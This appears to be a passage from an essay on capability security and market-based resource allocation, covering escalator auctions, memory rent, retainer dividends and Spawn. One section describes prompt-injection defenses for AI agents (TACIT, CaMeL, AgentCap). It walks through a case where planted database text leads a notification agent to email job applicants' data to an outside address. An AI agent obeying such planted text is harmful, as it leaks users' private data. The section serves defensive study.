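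In the essay *Scarce Objects*, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on smart contracts, explains that a basic capability determines whether a program may use something but does not limit how much it uses. His scarce objects limit the resources used in each call, the resources each ticket covers, and the number of tickets issued. In the 1988 design, the expense account that a client sends with a request has a similar purpose.

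### Capabilities for AI agents

Researchers have recently applied capabilities to AI agents, mainly because of *prompt injection*. An attacker can hide instructions in the web pages, emails and files an agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. If the agent holds its user's passwords and permissions for a whole session, the attacker can use them through the agent without breaking into anything.

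*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, the closest descendant of E. The agent acts by writing short programs in a restricted form of Scala, and the compiler checks which capabilities each program uses before letting it run. Secret data arrives in a wrapper that accepts only computations with no outside effects. For example, the agent can have a trusted model summarize a secret report, but the summary stays in the wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that tries to send it elsewhere.

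Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project with a folder of secrets. They gave each model 120 combinations of a task and a prompt injection, plus 11 malicious requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under a false pretext. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5 percent of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6 percent. MiniMax revealed them in response to 8 of the 11 malicious requests. The protection had little effect on ability. Agents using TACIT scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than ordinary agents on simulated customer service, and slightly lower on a set of programming problems, at 41.7 percent against 43.3.

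The test measured exactly the leak the wrapper was built to stop, so a perfect score is less surprising than it looks. Odersky and colleagues also list gaps in TACIT. An agent could signal a secret through how long a computation takes, and any outside program the agent starts runs beyond the compiler's control. Miller and Drexler found the same second gap in secure interpreters on insecure systems.

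In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a "capability" is a label attached to data, whereas in E it is a reference that lets its holder do something. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the system, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. Another model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted material. The software that runs the plan labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and checks those labels before each use of a tool. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with comparable performance on the tasks themselves.

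Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked whether that protection survives when agents give each other work. In one experiment, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarized it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague named Julie. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator put its summary into the message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as instructions from its user. The notification agent therefore emailed the information to the outside address.

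The notification agent in this attack could send email from the start. The planted text changed only what it did with that ability, and no agent gained access to a new tool. So a system may follow all its access rules and still do something its owner never wanted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately. None succeeded with a new version that sends data and instructions between agents through separate channels. Without protection, 36.1 percent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for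 the two strongest models. This is a large loss, although it seems to shrink as models improve.

Neither TACIT nor CaMeL is designed to limit how much an agent consumes. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a simple limit on quantity. Before each use of a tool, the agent must get a signed token that names the action and the resource, expires after a short time and allows a fixed number of calls. The agent can pass a token to a helper, but if the original token allows *b* calls, expires at time *e* and can be passed on *d* more times, the helper's token must cover the same action and resource, with *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

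These conditions compare each helper only with its parent, so they do not limit the helpers' combined total. If an agent with 5 calls could give 5 to each of three helpers, the helpers could make 15 calls between them. To prevent that, the system also has to subtract whatever the agent gives away from the agent's own balance, as a purse does.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two models on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks. It reduced the success rate of attacks for both models, and to zero for GPT-5.4. They ran each test only once, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary between runs.

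Zhang's *Agent libOS* (2026) keeps permission separate from budget. An operation goes ahead only if the agent has the right capability, the task allows it, any required human approval is in place and enough budget remains. In Zhang's words, "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures". All 33 tasks in the main test finished safely, with no unauthorized effects and no wrongly refused operations. Zhang says these results describe one setup and does not claim that they predict failure rates elsewhere.

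### Users who grant too much

The standard objection to all these systems is that people will give programs far more access than they need, and a capability system enforces whatever its users grant, even by mistake. Odersky and colleagues describe how users already often give coding agents a whole project folder, which may contain passwords and access keys. Asking for confirmation before each risky action doesn't help much, because people tire of the questions and stop reading them.

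Designers of capability systems reply that people grant programs too much access because granting it is a separate chore. When someone picks a file in a dialog box, they have already shown which file the program needs, so the system can hand over only that file without asking again. Miller's thesis presents CapDesk, a desktop environment written in E, as a working example of such principles.

This works well for a text editor but less well for an agent. Someone who asks an agent to sort out a billing dispute can't point to the relevant emails in advance, because finding them is part of the job. For such tasks, somebody has to write a policy. In TACIT's example of comparing contracts, the agent gets one document database, one file for its output, and a few tools that cannot send anything out. That is narrow enough to check by eye. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before it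 is used and flags dangerous combinations, such as access to private data together with a way to send messages outside.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system cannot make up for a policy that allows too much. Even their own sample policy for a bank account sets no limit on the amount of a payment, though it allows only one payment per token, within 30 seconds, and rejects a recipient whose name comes only from untrusted text.

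## How programs would bid for processor time and rent storage

A round-robin scheduler gives every process an equal turn, so a user can get more of the processor by starting more processes. A process is a running program, or a part of one that the machine schedules separately. If two users have one process each and one starts eight more, that user's share rises from half to nine tenths. Users pay nothing for extra processes, so both have a reason to keep adding them. *Markets and Computation* describes such a processor as a commons, like a pasture that everyone overgrazes because nobody pays for the grass.

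Linux has a partial remedy called autogrouping, which Kerrisk (2016) describes in *RFC*, a draft for the system's manual. It is meant to keep a desktop responsive while a large job runs many processes at once. The scheduler divides time among groups of processes, so a video player running beside a ten-process job gets half the processor instead of an eleventh. But the two groups get equal shares regardless of what their work is worth.

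Drexler and Miller proposed to auction each slice of processor time and to rent out memory by a similar method. Their algorithms had to meet two demands that seem to conflict. Systems programmers expect guarantees that hold regardless of cost, for example that a program still in use will never be removed from memory. A market requires someone to pay for everything, because otherwise programs that use resources others pay for will spread. Their compromise was the *well-funded object*, which has ready access to enough money for all the work it starts. It would usually represent a human user, and the guarantees would cover its work for as long as the user was willing to pay.

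### The escalating-bid auction

A process needs the processor to do anything, including bid for processor time. That rules out simple versions of auctions in which bidders respond to a rising or falling price. A sealed bid can wait in a list while its process is suspended, but if the price stays above the bid, the process never runs and so cannot raise it. Drexler and Miller compared this to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". A first-come, first-served queue avoids the problem, since every process eventually reaches the front, but then no process can pay to get there sooner.

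Their solution was to let bids rise by themselves. They pictured an auction house full of escalators, each moving at its own speed. A process places its bid on one of them and goes to sleep. If the bid starts at zero, its value at time *t* is

escalationRate × (*t* − timeOfBid)

On an escalator that rises by 2 per slice, a bid that starts at zero is worth 14 after seven slices. A process in more of a hurry can start higher, and the auction house backdates its bid to match. It records an opening bid of 6 at slice 100 as a zero bid from slice 97, because 6 ÷ 2 = 3, and by slice 104 that bid is also worth 14. Bids on the same escalator rise at the same speed, so they never change order, and the auction house can keep them sorted by their recorded times without recalculating their values.

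A negative opening bid works as a timer. A bid of −10 on the same escalator takes five slices to reach zero, and the process cannot run before then. Bids on a stationary escalator never rise, so it suits work worth doing only if the price falls low enough.

At the start of each slice, the auction house goes through these steps:

1. It compares the top bids on all the escalators and picks the highest.
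2. It moves the next bid on the winner's escalator up to the top, and then finds the highest remaining bid.
3. If the winner's account can cover its own bid, the winner pays the amount of the highest remaining bid and runs for one slice.
4. If the account cannot cover the bid, the process loses its place without running. The auction house enters a new bid for it on the stationary escalator, equal to whatever money it has left.

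Suppose the top bids are 18, 15 and 12, and the bid just behind the 18 is 17. The process that bid 18 wins and pays 17. If the auction house skipped step 2, it would charge only 15.

The usual argument for honest bidding in a second-price auction applies to a single sale. A process that loses one slice of processor time can win a later one, so it may do better to bid less than the slice is worth and wait. It controls how long it is likely to wait by choosing how fast an escalator raises its bid. When prices fluctuate, a process on a fast escalator runs soon but often buys at a peak and pays more than average, while one on a slow escalator tends to win when the price dips.

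The auction also takes little computing. Finding the winner requires one comparison per escalator, however many bids are waiting. The time to add or remove a bid grows only with the logarithm of the number of bids on that escalator.

### Why no process waits forever

Drexler and Miller gave two arguments that a waiting process will eventually run. The first applies to every rising escalator. In an open system, a high price for processor time gives owners a reason to add processors and users a reason to use less. The price therefore has some upper limit, and a bid that keeps rising will pass it.

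That argument fails on a machine whose users keep bidding whatever the price and whose owner adds no capacity. For such cases the auction house caps opening bids, which guarantees a turn only to processes on the fastest escalator. Suppose the cap is 50, the fastest escalator raises bids by 5 per time slice, and a process called Z places a bid of zero on it.

- After 10 slices, either Z has run or its bid has reached 50.
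- From then on, no new bid can open above Z's, and no bid anywhere rises faster. So nothing that arrives later can overtake Z, and neither can any bid already below it.
- Only a limited number of bids, say *k*, are above Z's at that moment. When one of them wins, its process runs and has to enter the auction again with a new bid, which is behind Z's.
- Z therefore runs after at most *k* more slices have gone to other processes.

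The proof assumes that Z can pay its bid. A process that runs short of money drops to the stationary escalator, where it is not guaranteed to run.

The wait can also be long. During the first 10 slices, a rival could place a thousand bids of 50 on the fastest escalator, and Z would wait behind all of them. But the rival would pay at least 50 for each of its thousand slices, or at least 50,000 in total, whereas under equal turns it could crowd Z out without paying. Drexler and Miller left open how to choose the maximum. A lower one shortens the guaranteed wait but limits how far an urgent job can move ahead by bidding more.

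### What sets the price

Suppose nine processes share a processor, and each places a new zero bid as soon as its turn ends. Four are on an escalator that rises by 1 per slice, three on one that rises by 2, and two on one that rises by 5. During each slice, the waiting bids grow by a total of 4 + 6 + 10 = 20. Each winning bid is removed from the total, so the total stays steady only if winning bids average 20. The winner pays the second-highest bid, but Drexler and Miller assumed that there are enough similar bids for this to be close to the winning bid, which gives a steady price of about 20.

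Each process waits until its bid reaches that price, so a process whose bid rises by *R* per slice gets a share of about *R*/20:

| Rise per slice | Processes | Slices from one turn to the next | Share of each process | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 50% |

A process on the fastest escalator pays 20 every fourth slice, an average of 5 per slice. In general, a process that keeps bidding this way spends about *R* per slice whatever the price. When more bidders arrive, it spends the same amount and gets less time.

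Under the default bidding strategy, a user who starts extra processes still gets more processor time but has to pay for it. By default, a program whose author hasn't thought about bidding places a zero bid on the fastest escalator. If every program does this, the processes take equal turns, as before, but now they pay for them. Suppose two users have ten processes each, and every bid rises by 1 per slice. The price of a slice is about 20, and each user gets half the time, paying about 10 per slice when averaged over all slices. If one user starts eighty more processes, the price rises to about 100. That user now gets nine tenths of the time and pays an average of about 90. The other user still pays an average of about 10, but gets a tenth of the time instead of half.

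The auction makes the first user pay the same price as everyone else for the extra time, and it lets the second user win time back by spending more. This satisfies one of Drexler and Miller's conditions, that no process should be able to force a high price on a competitor while avoiding that price itself. But the auction does not protect anyone's share. To get back to half, the second user would also have to spend about 90 per slice, which a user with only 10 cannot do.

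A process with a rising bid also can't be certain when it will run, which is a problem for jobs with fixed deadlines. Drexler and Miller suggested that an owner could auction some of the slices and sell the rest another way, perhaps through a futures market. *Markets and Computation* describes one version, in which a process buys the right to a slice of a certain length at some point within a certain period. That right should cost less than a specific slice, because it leaves the seller more freedom in dealing with other customers.

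The escalator reappeared in 2020 in a proposal for Ethereum, a blockchain whose users bid for space in the next block, or batch of transactions. At the time, a user whose fee was too low might have to sign and send the transaction again with a higher one. Finlay (2020), in *EIP-2593*, proposed that users sign once and state a starting fee, a maximum fee and how long the fee should take to rise from one to the other. A fee that rises from 10 to 50 over 20 blocks goes up by 2 per block, so after 6 blocks the user would pay 22.

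As Deribit Insights pointed out, users would still have paid whatever their bid had reached, as in other first-price auctions. This removes the part of the 1988 design that discourages guessing. Under a second-price rule, though, whoever chose the transactions could have added fake bids to raise the price. Finlay expected the escalator to do better than the rival proposal under every condition he considered, but he based this on reasoning about users' likely strategies and called for a deeper simulation. Ethereum lists his proposal as stagnant.

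### Expense accounts

A process usually needs processor time because another program has requested something from it, so the requesting program should pay. Drexler and Miller call the requesting program the *client* and the program that does the work the *consultant*. Every process pays its running costs from its current expense account. A client's request includes access to the client's account, which the consultant uses while it works on the request.

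Suppose a dispatcher program has 100 units of currency and asks a route planner to plan tomorrow's deliveries. The planner bids for processor time with the dispatcher's money. When it needs distances, it lets a map database draw on the same account. The programmers don't have to write charging code for any of the three programs. The planner and the database only cover their costs, and no part of the job stops halfway as long as the account has money in it.

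A consultant can earn a profit by paying its costs from its own account and taking its fee from the client's. But the basic arrangement doesn't limit the fee, and every program in the chain has access to all 100 units. This is dangerous unless the programs trust each other.

A careful client therefore sends a capped account. The dispatcher opens a new account, puts 8 units in it and passes on that one instead. Even if the planner starts fifty helpers, they all draw on the same 8 units, so the dispatcher cannot lose more than that. However, if the job costs 9, the work stops unfinished and the dispatcher has spent 8 units for nothing. A consultant that knows its minimum cost can avoid this by moving that sum into a separate account before it starts.

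A client that only needs to measure what a job costs can give the consultant a *shadow account*, which passes every charge through to the real account and keeps a running total. When the work is done, the client reads the total and closes the shadow account. It can use that total to choose between this consultant and another next time.

Passing money along with requests was not new. Drexler and Miller note that an earlier programming language, Act 2, had the same rule for what it called sponsors. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a market for idle workstation time, also called Spawn, in which each task also funded the tasks it started.

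### Renting memory

A program uses the processor one slice at a time, but it may hold memory for years. Drexler and Miller therefore proposed renting out memory at a rate set by auction. The owner, or *landlord*, keeps a list of bids. Each bid offers a price per unit for a certain amount of memory, which may not exceed about 1 percent of the total.

In the paper's example, a machine has 10 megabytes of memory, and the largest request allowed is 100 kilobytes, or 1 percent of the total. The landlord starts with the highest bid and works down the list until it reaches a request that doesn't fit in the remaining space. It stops there, and every successful bidder pays the price offered in that failed request. Suppose 60 kilobytes are left and the next bidder wants 80 kilobytes at 3 units per kilobyte. That bidder gets nothing, and all the successful bidders pay 3 per kilobyte, including any that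 offered 10. The 60 kilobytes stay empty, even if someone further down the list wanted only 40. But while any bidder is waiting, the landlord leaves less than 100 kilobytes empty, so it rents out at least 99 percent of the memory.

Each tenant also states the price at which it would rather leave. Suppose a newcomer offers 6 per kilobyte for 80 kilobytes. The landlord has 60 free and needs 20 more, so it asks the tenant with the lowest leaving price, say 4, to move out or name a higher price. It continues in order of leaving price until it has enough space or reaches a tenant whose leaving price is at least 6. Tenants that leave get back the unused part of their rent.

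As in a second-price auction, another program's bid usually sets the rent. But a program large enough to need 300 kilobytes has to make three requests, and if the third fails, its own bid on that request sets the rent for the other two. It therefore has a reason to bid less on the third request than the memory is worth to it.

Tenants pay rent in advance, plus a deposit to cover the cost of clearing the memory when they leave. If rent were due at the end of the period, a program could fill the memory, spend its money elsewhere and leave the landlord unpaid. In a system where successful programs multiply, this strategy would spread.

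Once memory and processor time both have prices, programs can use more of one to save on the other. *Markets and Computation* says that a program should store a result, instead of computing it again each time, if the rent per period is lower than the number of requests per period multiplied by the cost of recomputing. A result that costs 3 to compute and gets two requests per period is worth storing at any rent below 6. When memory becomes scarce and rents rise, programs discard the results that save the least.

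A program would also have to choose where to be stored. Fast memory would cost more to rent than disk space, just as an office in a business district costs more than one in a suburb. The higher rent would let the program answer faster, which is worthwhile if its customers will pay enough for the speed.

### Eviction as garbage collection

Garbage collection is how a machine finds objects that a program no longer needs and reuses their memory. An object may be garbage if no other object refers to it, but this test fails for loops. If A refers to B, B to C and C back to A, each appears to be needed even when nothing outside the loop uses any of them.

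On one machine, a collector can start from the running programs, follow every reference and delete whatever it doesn't reach. This is much harder when A, B and C are on machines owned by three different companies. One known method moves the objects onto a single machine, where a collector can detect the loop. But sending an object to another company's machine exposes its contents, which breaks encapsulation.

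In Drexler and Miller's system, an object pays rent on its storage from what it charges for its services. If that isn't enough, it asks the clients that hold references to it for a *retainer fee*. An object that still cannot pay loses its storage, so nobody has to find loops of unused objects that refer to one another.

Suppose programs A, B and C form a loop, have 30 units of money between them, and each owe 2 units of rent per period. They can charge each other retainer fees, but the loop still loses 6 units every period. Its money runs out after five periods, and each landlord evicts its own tenant without having seen the contents of the other two. If a client outside the loop still needed A, the client's fees could keep all three in memory. Some blockchains have since charged for storage, for similar reasons.

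Retainer fees matter most for objects that are valuable but rarely used. Drexler and Miller give the example of a program with plans for dealing with an approaching asteroid. It may earn nothing from use for centuries, so it depends on clients who will pay to keep it available.

Clients can also limit how much they will pay. Ordinary programming languages offer a strong reference, which keeps an object in memory unconditionally, and sometimes a weak one, which does nothing to keep it. Drexler and Miller add a *threshold pointer*, which pays for an object only up to a set amount. These amounts are combined, so if three clients will each pay up to 2 units, an object with a rent of 5 can stay even though no client would pay for it alone.

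### Why clients would avoid the fee

The arithmetic of threshold pointers works only if clients pay what the object is worth to them. But any client that expects the others to cover the rent has a reason to pay nothing and use the object anyway. Clients that pay would also have higher costs than competitors that don't, so in a competitive market they would gradually disappear.

Dividing an object's rent equally among its clients does not help, because some clients can lower their share by going through a middleman. If three clients share a rent of 30, each pays 10. If two of them set up a middleman and reach the object through it, the object counts only two clients and charges each 15. Those two then pay 7.50 each, while the honest client pays 15. To prevent this, the system would have to forbid one object from acting on behalf of another, which would also forbid much ordinary business.

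If an object divides its rent according to how much use its clients say they expect, the clients may lie. Drexler and Miller also considered letting clients bid for the right to pay the retainer and collect a charge on later use, but rejected this because it rewarded clients for misleading others about their plans.

### The dividend algorithm

One proposal treats the retainer fee, which a client pays to keep an object in memory, as an investment. The client earns a dividend each time any client uses the object, and users fund these dividends through a surcharge. A client that doesn't contribute to the retainer can still use the object, but it pays the surcharge and earns no dividends.

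Suppose the object needs a fee *F*. One client will really use it *n* times and reports that it expects *N* uses. All the other clients together will use it *m* times and report *M*. The object then does the following:

- It asks the client for a share of the fee in proportion to its report, *F* × *N*/(*N* + *M*).
- If everyone pays in full, it promises the client a dividend of *F* × *N*/(*N* + *M*)² per use, and promises the others *F* × *M*/(*N* + *M*)² between them.
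- Each time anyone uses the object, it collects a surcharge equal to all these dividends together and pays them out.

If a client pays only part of its share, its report is reduced in proportion, which lowers its dividend. The object then requests the missing money from the clients that did pay, and they earn further dividends on it.

The client's total cost is its share of the fee, plus the dividends it pays to others when it uses the object, minus the dividends it receives when they do:

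cost = *F* × *N*/(*N* + *M*) + *n* × *F* × *M*/(*N* + *M*)² − *m* × *F* × *N*/(*N* + *M*)²

In Drexler and Miller's example, the fee is 10, the client will use the object five times, and the other clients will also use it five times and report this correctly. The formula then gives these costs for different reports:

| Uses the client reports | Share of the fee | Dividends paid to others | Dividends received | Total cost |
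|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 5.10 | 2.04 | 5.92 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 5.56 |

The client does best by reporting its use truthfully. If it reports no use, it avoids the fee but pays twice as much in the end. With honest reports, every client pays in proportion to its use, here 1 unit per use. A middleman then has no advantage, because two clients behind it still pay for the same number of uses.

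This result depends on the other clients being honest or, at least, right in total. In general the cheapest report is

*N* = (2*n* + *m* − *M*)/(1 + *m*/*M*)

which equals *n* when *M* = *m*. Suppose the others will use the object five times but report ten. A client that expects 5 uses should then report 3.33, while one that expects 20 should report 23.33. So a client can profit from other clients' errors, but only if it knows how large they are and how its own use compares with theirs. Drexler and Miller thought that clients would rarely have this information, since each one sees only its own bill. That is weaker than the guarantee in a single second-price auction, where honest bidding is best whatever the others do.

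The problem is worse if all the other clients report zero, because the formula then gives almost zero for the last client's report too. That client pays the whole fee however small its report is, but its dividend per use is the fee divided by its report, which grows without limit as the report shrinks. In practice, a surcharge that large would drive users to a competing object or to another copy of the same one. Drexler and Miller add that the object can invest in itself on behalf of clients it expects but doesn't have yet, which keeps the total above zero. They expected a full analysis of the best behavior to be complex.

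The simple version also lets the surcharge on a long-lived object grow without limit, because every fee adds to the dividends and nothing reduces them. Drexler and Miller therefore make old dividends fade. Each time the object collects a fee, it first multiplies the existing dividends by e^(−*WL*), where *L* is the time since the last collection and *W* determines how quickly they fade. A client that uses the object *u* times per day should now report about *u*/*W*. If *W* is 0.1 per day, a client with 3 uses per day reports 30. The surcharge settles at roughly the daily fee divided by the number of daily uses, so a fee of 10 per day and 20 uses per day give a surcharge of about half a unit per use.

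### Finding the money in time

Correct incentives do not help if the money arrives after the rent is due. An object that is short of money first asks its clients for retainer fees. If this doesn't raise enough, it sends them an alert. Clients that cannot pay forward the alert to their own clients until it reaches an object with enough money. The payment then travels back down the chain.

The time this takes grows with the length of the chain. If there are 40 steps between the object and a user willing to pay, and each message takes a second, the money arrives after a round trip of 80 seconds. A landlord that gives 60 seconds' notice will already have evicted the object. Drexler and Miller call this the greatest problem with the alert mechanism, and concede that in the worst case it works only if alerts take almost no time compared with a rent period. The delay undermines the guarantee they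 wanted to preserve, that an object stays in memory while a well-funded user still needs it.

Objects could avoid most alerts by keeping cash in reserve, but they need a rule for how much to keep. Reserving last period's expenses plus a safety margin fails when objects charge each other in a loop, because each object's margin becomes part of the next object's expenses. With three objects and a margin of 10 percent, demands grow by about a third with each trip around the loop.

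Drexler and Miller propose instead to send estimates of future rent through the network separately from the money. In a loop that has clients outside it, these estimates converge, though slowly, and they may be biased. Objects also have an incentive to underreport their costs, like contractors who bid low to win a job and raise the price later.

Drexler and Miller also describe a use for gambling. Suppose an object has 50 units and receives an alert for 100. It has 10 clients, and sending each of them an alert costs 1 unit. If it alerts them, it will pay 110 in total. It could instead bet its 50 units on a fair double-or-nothing wager. If it wins, it can pay the bill at a cost of only its original 50 units. If it loses, it has to send the alerts after all and pays 160 in total. The average is 105, so the bet saves 5 units on average. Drexler and Miller call their numbers absurd, but the principle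 holds whenever a little more money would avoid a large fixed cost. Copies of the same program could get a similar benefit by sharing their reserves. Drexler and Miller thought evolution would favor such sharing for the same reason it favors cooperation among genetically identical animals in a colony.

### Trust and overhead

The dividend algorithm encourages clients to report their use honestly, but the object has no incentive to pay them. It could keep the surcharge or underreport its uses. Drexler and Miller acknowledge that many of their algorithms make sense only among objects that trust each other to follow them. As a starting solution, they propose that the programming environment supply one small set of standard objects to handle rent and fees for everyone. These objects would recognize each other and could rely on each other's behavior. This should work at first, but the decentralized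 market would then begin with shared software that everyone has to trust.

Drexler and Miller say that the processor auction has about as much overhead per decision as ordinary schedulers. Their storage algorithms have far more overhead than ordinary garbage collection, so the two would not use these algorithms for the small pieces of data that a program constantly creates and discards. They suggest renting a large program one block of memory and letting the program manage it by conventional means. The algorithms also suit cases where eviction does little harm, such as clearing a spare copy of some data or moving an object to slower storage. In these cases, a late payment causes a delay instead of destroying something that a user still needs.

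Random charging can reduce the accounting work for small processes, because most of their turns need no accounting. An ordinary equal-turns scheduler buys time at the auction and shares it among them. At random moments, on average once every *T* slices, it checks which process is running and charges that process for *T* slices. Over a long period, a process that uses 2 percent of the time will be running at about 2 percent of the checks, so it pays about 2 percent of the bill.

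Drexler and Miller printed the code for the alert mechanism in an appendix, noting that nobody had run it. They argued that markets would be worthwhile even with heavy overhead, because the alternative was "doing something blatantly wrong with polished efficiency". That comparison favors the market by assuming a bad scheduler. If a simple scheduler gets allocation nearly right, a market is worth using only if the benefit of its better decisions exceeds the overhead of its auctions, bills and alerts.

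## The case for central allocation, and how market systems performed

A company that owns its machines and writes its own programs can often do without a market. Because the programs all serve the company, it has no reason to write them to request more than they need. It can rank the jobs, give each team a quota of machine time, and adjust both when priorities change. Nobody has to work out bids, keep accounts or guard against people who manipulate an auction.

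Enterprise, Malone's task-sharing system, didn't use prices. It usually gave a job to the idle workstation with the earliest estimated finish time. According to Waldspurger and colleagues, Malone's simulations showed that sharing jobs this way performed significantly better than running each job on its home machine, over a wide range of conditions. Users couldn't choose a slower machine in return for paying less, but an owner who only wants all the work finished soon may not need that option.

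A market also leaves the owner to decide whose work matters most. Someone has to give each team its starting money, and a team with twice as much can buy roughly twice as much machine time. An owner who wants to protect small experiments or new teams can do so directly with a quota, but in a market has to guess correctly how much money they will need.

Sutherland's auction was one of several pricing schemes that researchers published in the late 1960s. Shneidman and colleagues say this work was short-lived because the schemes were too complex for the benefit they brought, and because the users of a shared computer mostly cooperated and answered to the same organization. Researchers turned instead to scheduling methods that kept machines busy.

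### When a market is worth the trouble

By 2005 many researchers were using systems that no single organization controlled, such as PlanetLab, a worldwide network of machines that its members contributed for experiments. The load on its machines could reach many times their capacity. Shneidman and colleagues argue that markets make sense for systems like this, where users have competing goals and need combinations of resources from different owners, demand exceeds supply, and there are too many jobs for a committee to review. The owners also have little reason to add machines unless someone pays them. Shneidman and colleagues add that nobody should design auctions for a community that doesn't care about efficiency or revenue.

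They expected most of the difficulties to come from using markets rather than from auction theory. A seller can't easily divide a computer into separate goods, because memory is useless without some processor time. A buyer has to predict what a program will need, often hours or days ahead. A buyer who asks for too little memory may win an allocation that can't run the program, but asking for too much makes losing more likely. The buyer also has to value the resources, and few researchers could say what four hours of processor time are worth to them a week before a conference deadline.

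Almost all the markets researchers had deployed used invented currencies, which cause further problems. Heavy users run out, people who leave or hoard take money out of circulation, and each new member's starting credit adds to inflation. Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money, though they knew researchers would dislike losing machine time to a richer laboratory. They also warned that people might accept a worse allocation from a simple queue if the market was too hard to use.

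In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler give several reasons for the absence of agoric systems. Better programming tools had let one person, or a small group whose members trusted each other, build ever larger programs, so few people urgently needed to cooperate with strangers. Markets were not worth their overhead in small systems, and programmers had so far managed to enlarge their systems without them. The large research networks of the time served universities and governments, where a good reputation already rewarded people who wrote useful software. Miller and Drexler expected markets to become desirable as networks grew.

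Networks did grow, but market-based allocation didn't spread with them. In 2005 Kevin Lai, who had helped design a market for computing resources called Tycoon at HP's laboratories, wrote in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* that 17 years of research had not produced one such system that anyone could buy or download. The small size of networks therefore can't have been the only obstacle. Lai thought that system designers still doubted whether markets were useful, fair and predictable enough, and he set out to address those doubts.

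### What happens when users stop cooperating

Lai mainly argues that central allocation depends on users being honest but doesn't reward them for it. If users set their own priorities, each has a reason to claim the highest one. An administrator could set the priorities instead, but would have to monitor every user's work and keep adjusting the priorities, which is laborious and leads to mistakes.

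He tested this in a simulation of ten users sharing one processor for 1,000 seconds. Each task had a size, a deadline and a value between 0 and 1, and it earned something for its user only if it finished in time. The system stayed productive even under heavy load when users gave each task a priority equal to its value. If they all claimed the maximum priority, the value of the finished work fell to zero at that load, because the processor divided its time among tasks that then missed their deadlines.

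In the market version, each user received 1 credit per second and could save it. The processor divided its time in proportion to what users were spending. Users spent according to the formula

spending per second = balance × value of the task / time left before its deadline

A user with 60 credits and a task worth 0.5 due in 30 seconds would spend 1 credit per second. Under these rules, the system was as productive as it had been with honest users.

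The simulation supports both sides, since it shows that a market can substitute for honesty among users but that honest users do just as well without one. As Malone had argued, an owner who controls all the programs can simply write honest ones. Lai also had every user in the market follow the same formula, so the simulation couldn't show whether a user could do better by manipulating the bidding.

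Users can manipulate central schedulers too. Ng (2011) points out in *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems* that if a scheduler always runs the job with the earliest deadline, users can report false deadlines. TeraGrid, a network of computers for scientists, relied on committees to read each request. Ng considered this process too slow for a large system and also open to manipulation.

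Lai's paper answers two other doubts about markets. The first is that someone could save up credits and then crowd everyone else out. Lai replies that the system could move credits from rich users to poor ones, though this would give users less reason to spend carefully. The second is that nobody could count on getting a machine when they needed it. He replies that the market could sell reservations. Some reserved time would go to waste, but its price would discourage people who didn't need it. He also warns against borrowing auctions designed for people. If a website needs extra machines to handle a surge of visitors, the surge may be over before an auction that lasts hours has closed.

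### Spawn

Spawn, the market for idle workstation time at Xerox, was the first test of these ideas on a real network. People could offer time on their workstations for sale when they weren't using them. Each machine ran its own sealed-bid, second-price auction for the next slice of time, and the winning program had the machine to itself. If only one program bid, it paid nothing. The running program could keep the machine by paying the going price for another slice. If it exceeded the time it had bought, Spawn shut it down.

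A large job in Spawn was a tree of programs. The manager program at the top ran on the user's own machine and received a steady flow of money, which it divided among the helper programs it started. Helpers that were also managers divided their share further. A manager could favor its most productive helpers or keep some money in reserve, but it could not create money. The job grew when prices were low, because the helpers at the ends of the branches could afford to start more helpers on other machines, and it shrank when prices rose.

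People decided how much money entered at the top. Administrators negotiated each user's income, and some users could earn more by selling time on their own workstations. The rule against creating money held only if nobody attacked the system. Waldspurger and colleagues say that Spawn was not secure and that they made no attempt to stop users from forging currency or cheating other programs.

To measure the market's overhead, Spawn's developers ran a single job on up to nine machines, a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an average by running many random trials. With 60-second slices, the machines completed trials at 89.7 percent of the rate they could have reached without Spawn, a loss of 10.3 percent. With 120-second slices, the loss fell to 7.6 percent. Most of the loss came from detailed record-keeping and from loading every program from one file server, rather than from the auctions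 themselves.

The next question was whether money bought the right amount of machine time. These are the results of two simulated runs, each with three competing jobs:

| Simulated machines | Shares of the money | Shares of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 52%, 31%, 17% |
| 36 | 63%, 31%, 6% | 68%, 26%, 6% |

In another experiment, an urgent job with 70 percent of the money joined two others on a network of six machines. It won its first slice of machine time after about two and a half minutes and then held roughly 60 percent of the total. Prices also reflected quality. Programs rated one type of workstation as 1.4 times as useful as another, and its price settled at about 1.7 times the other's.

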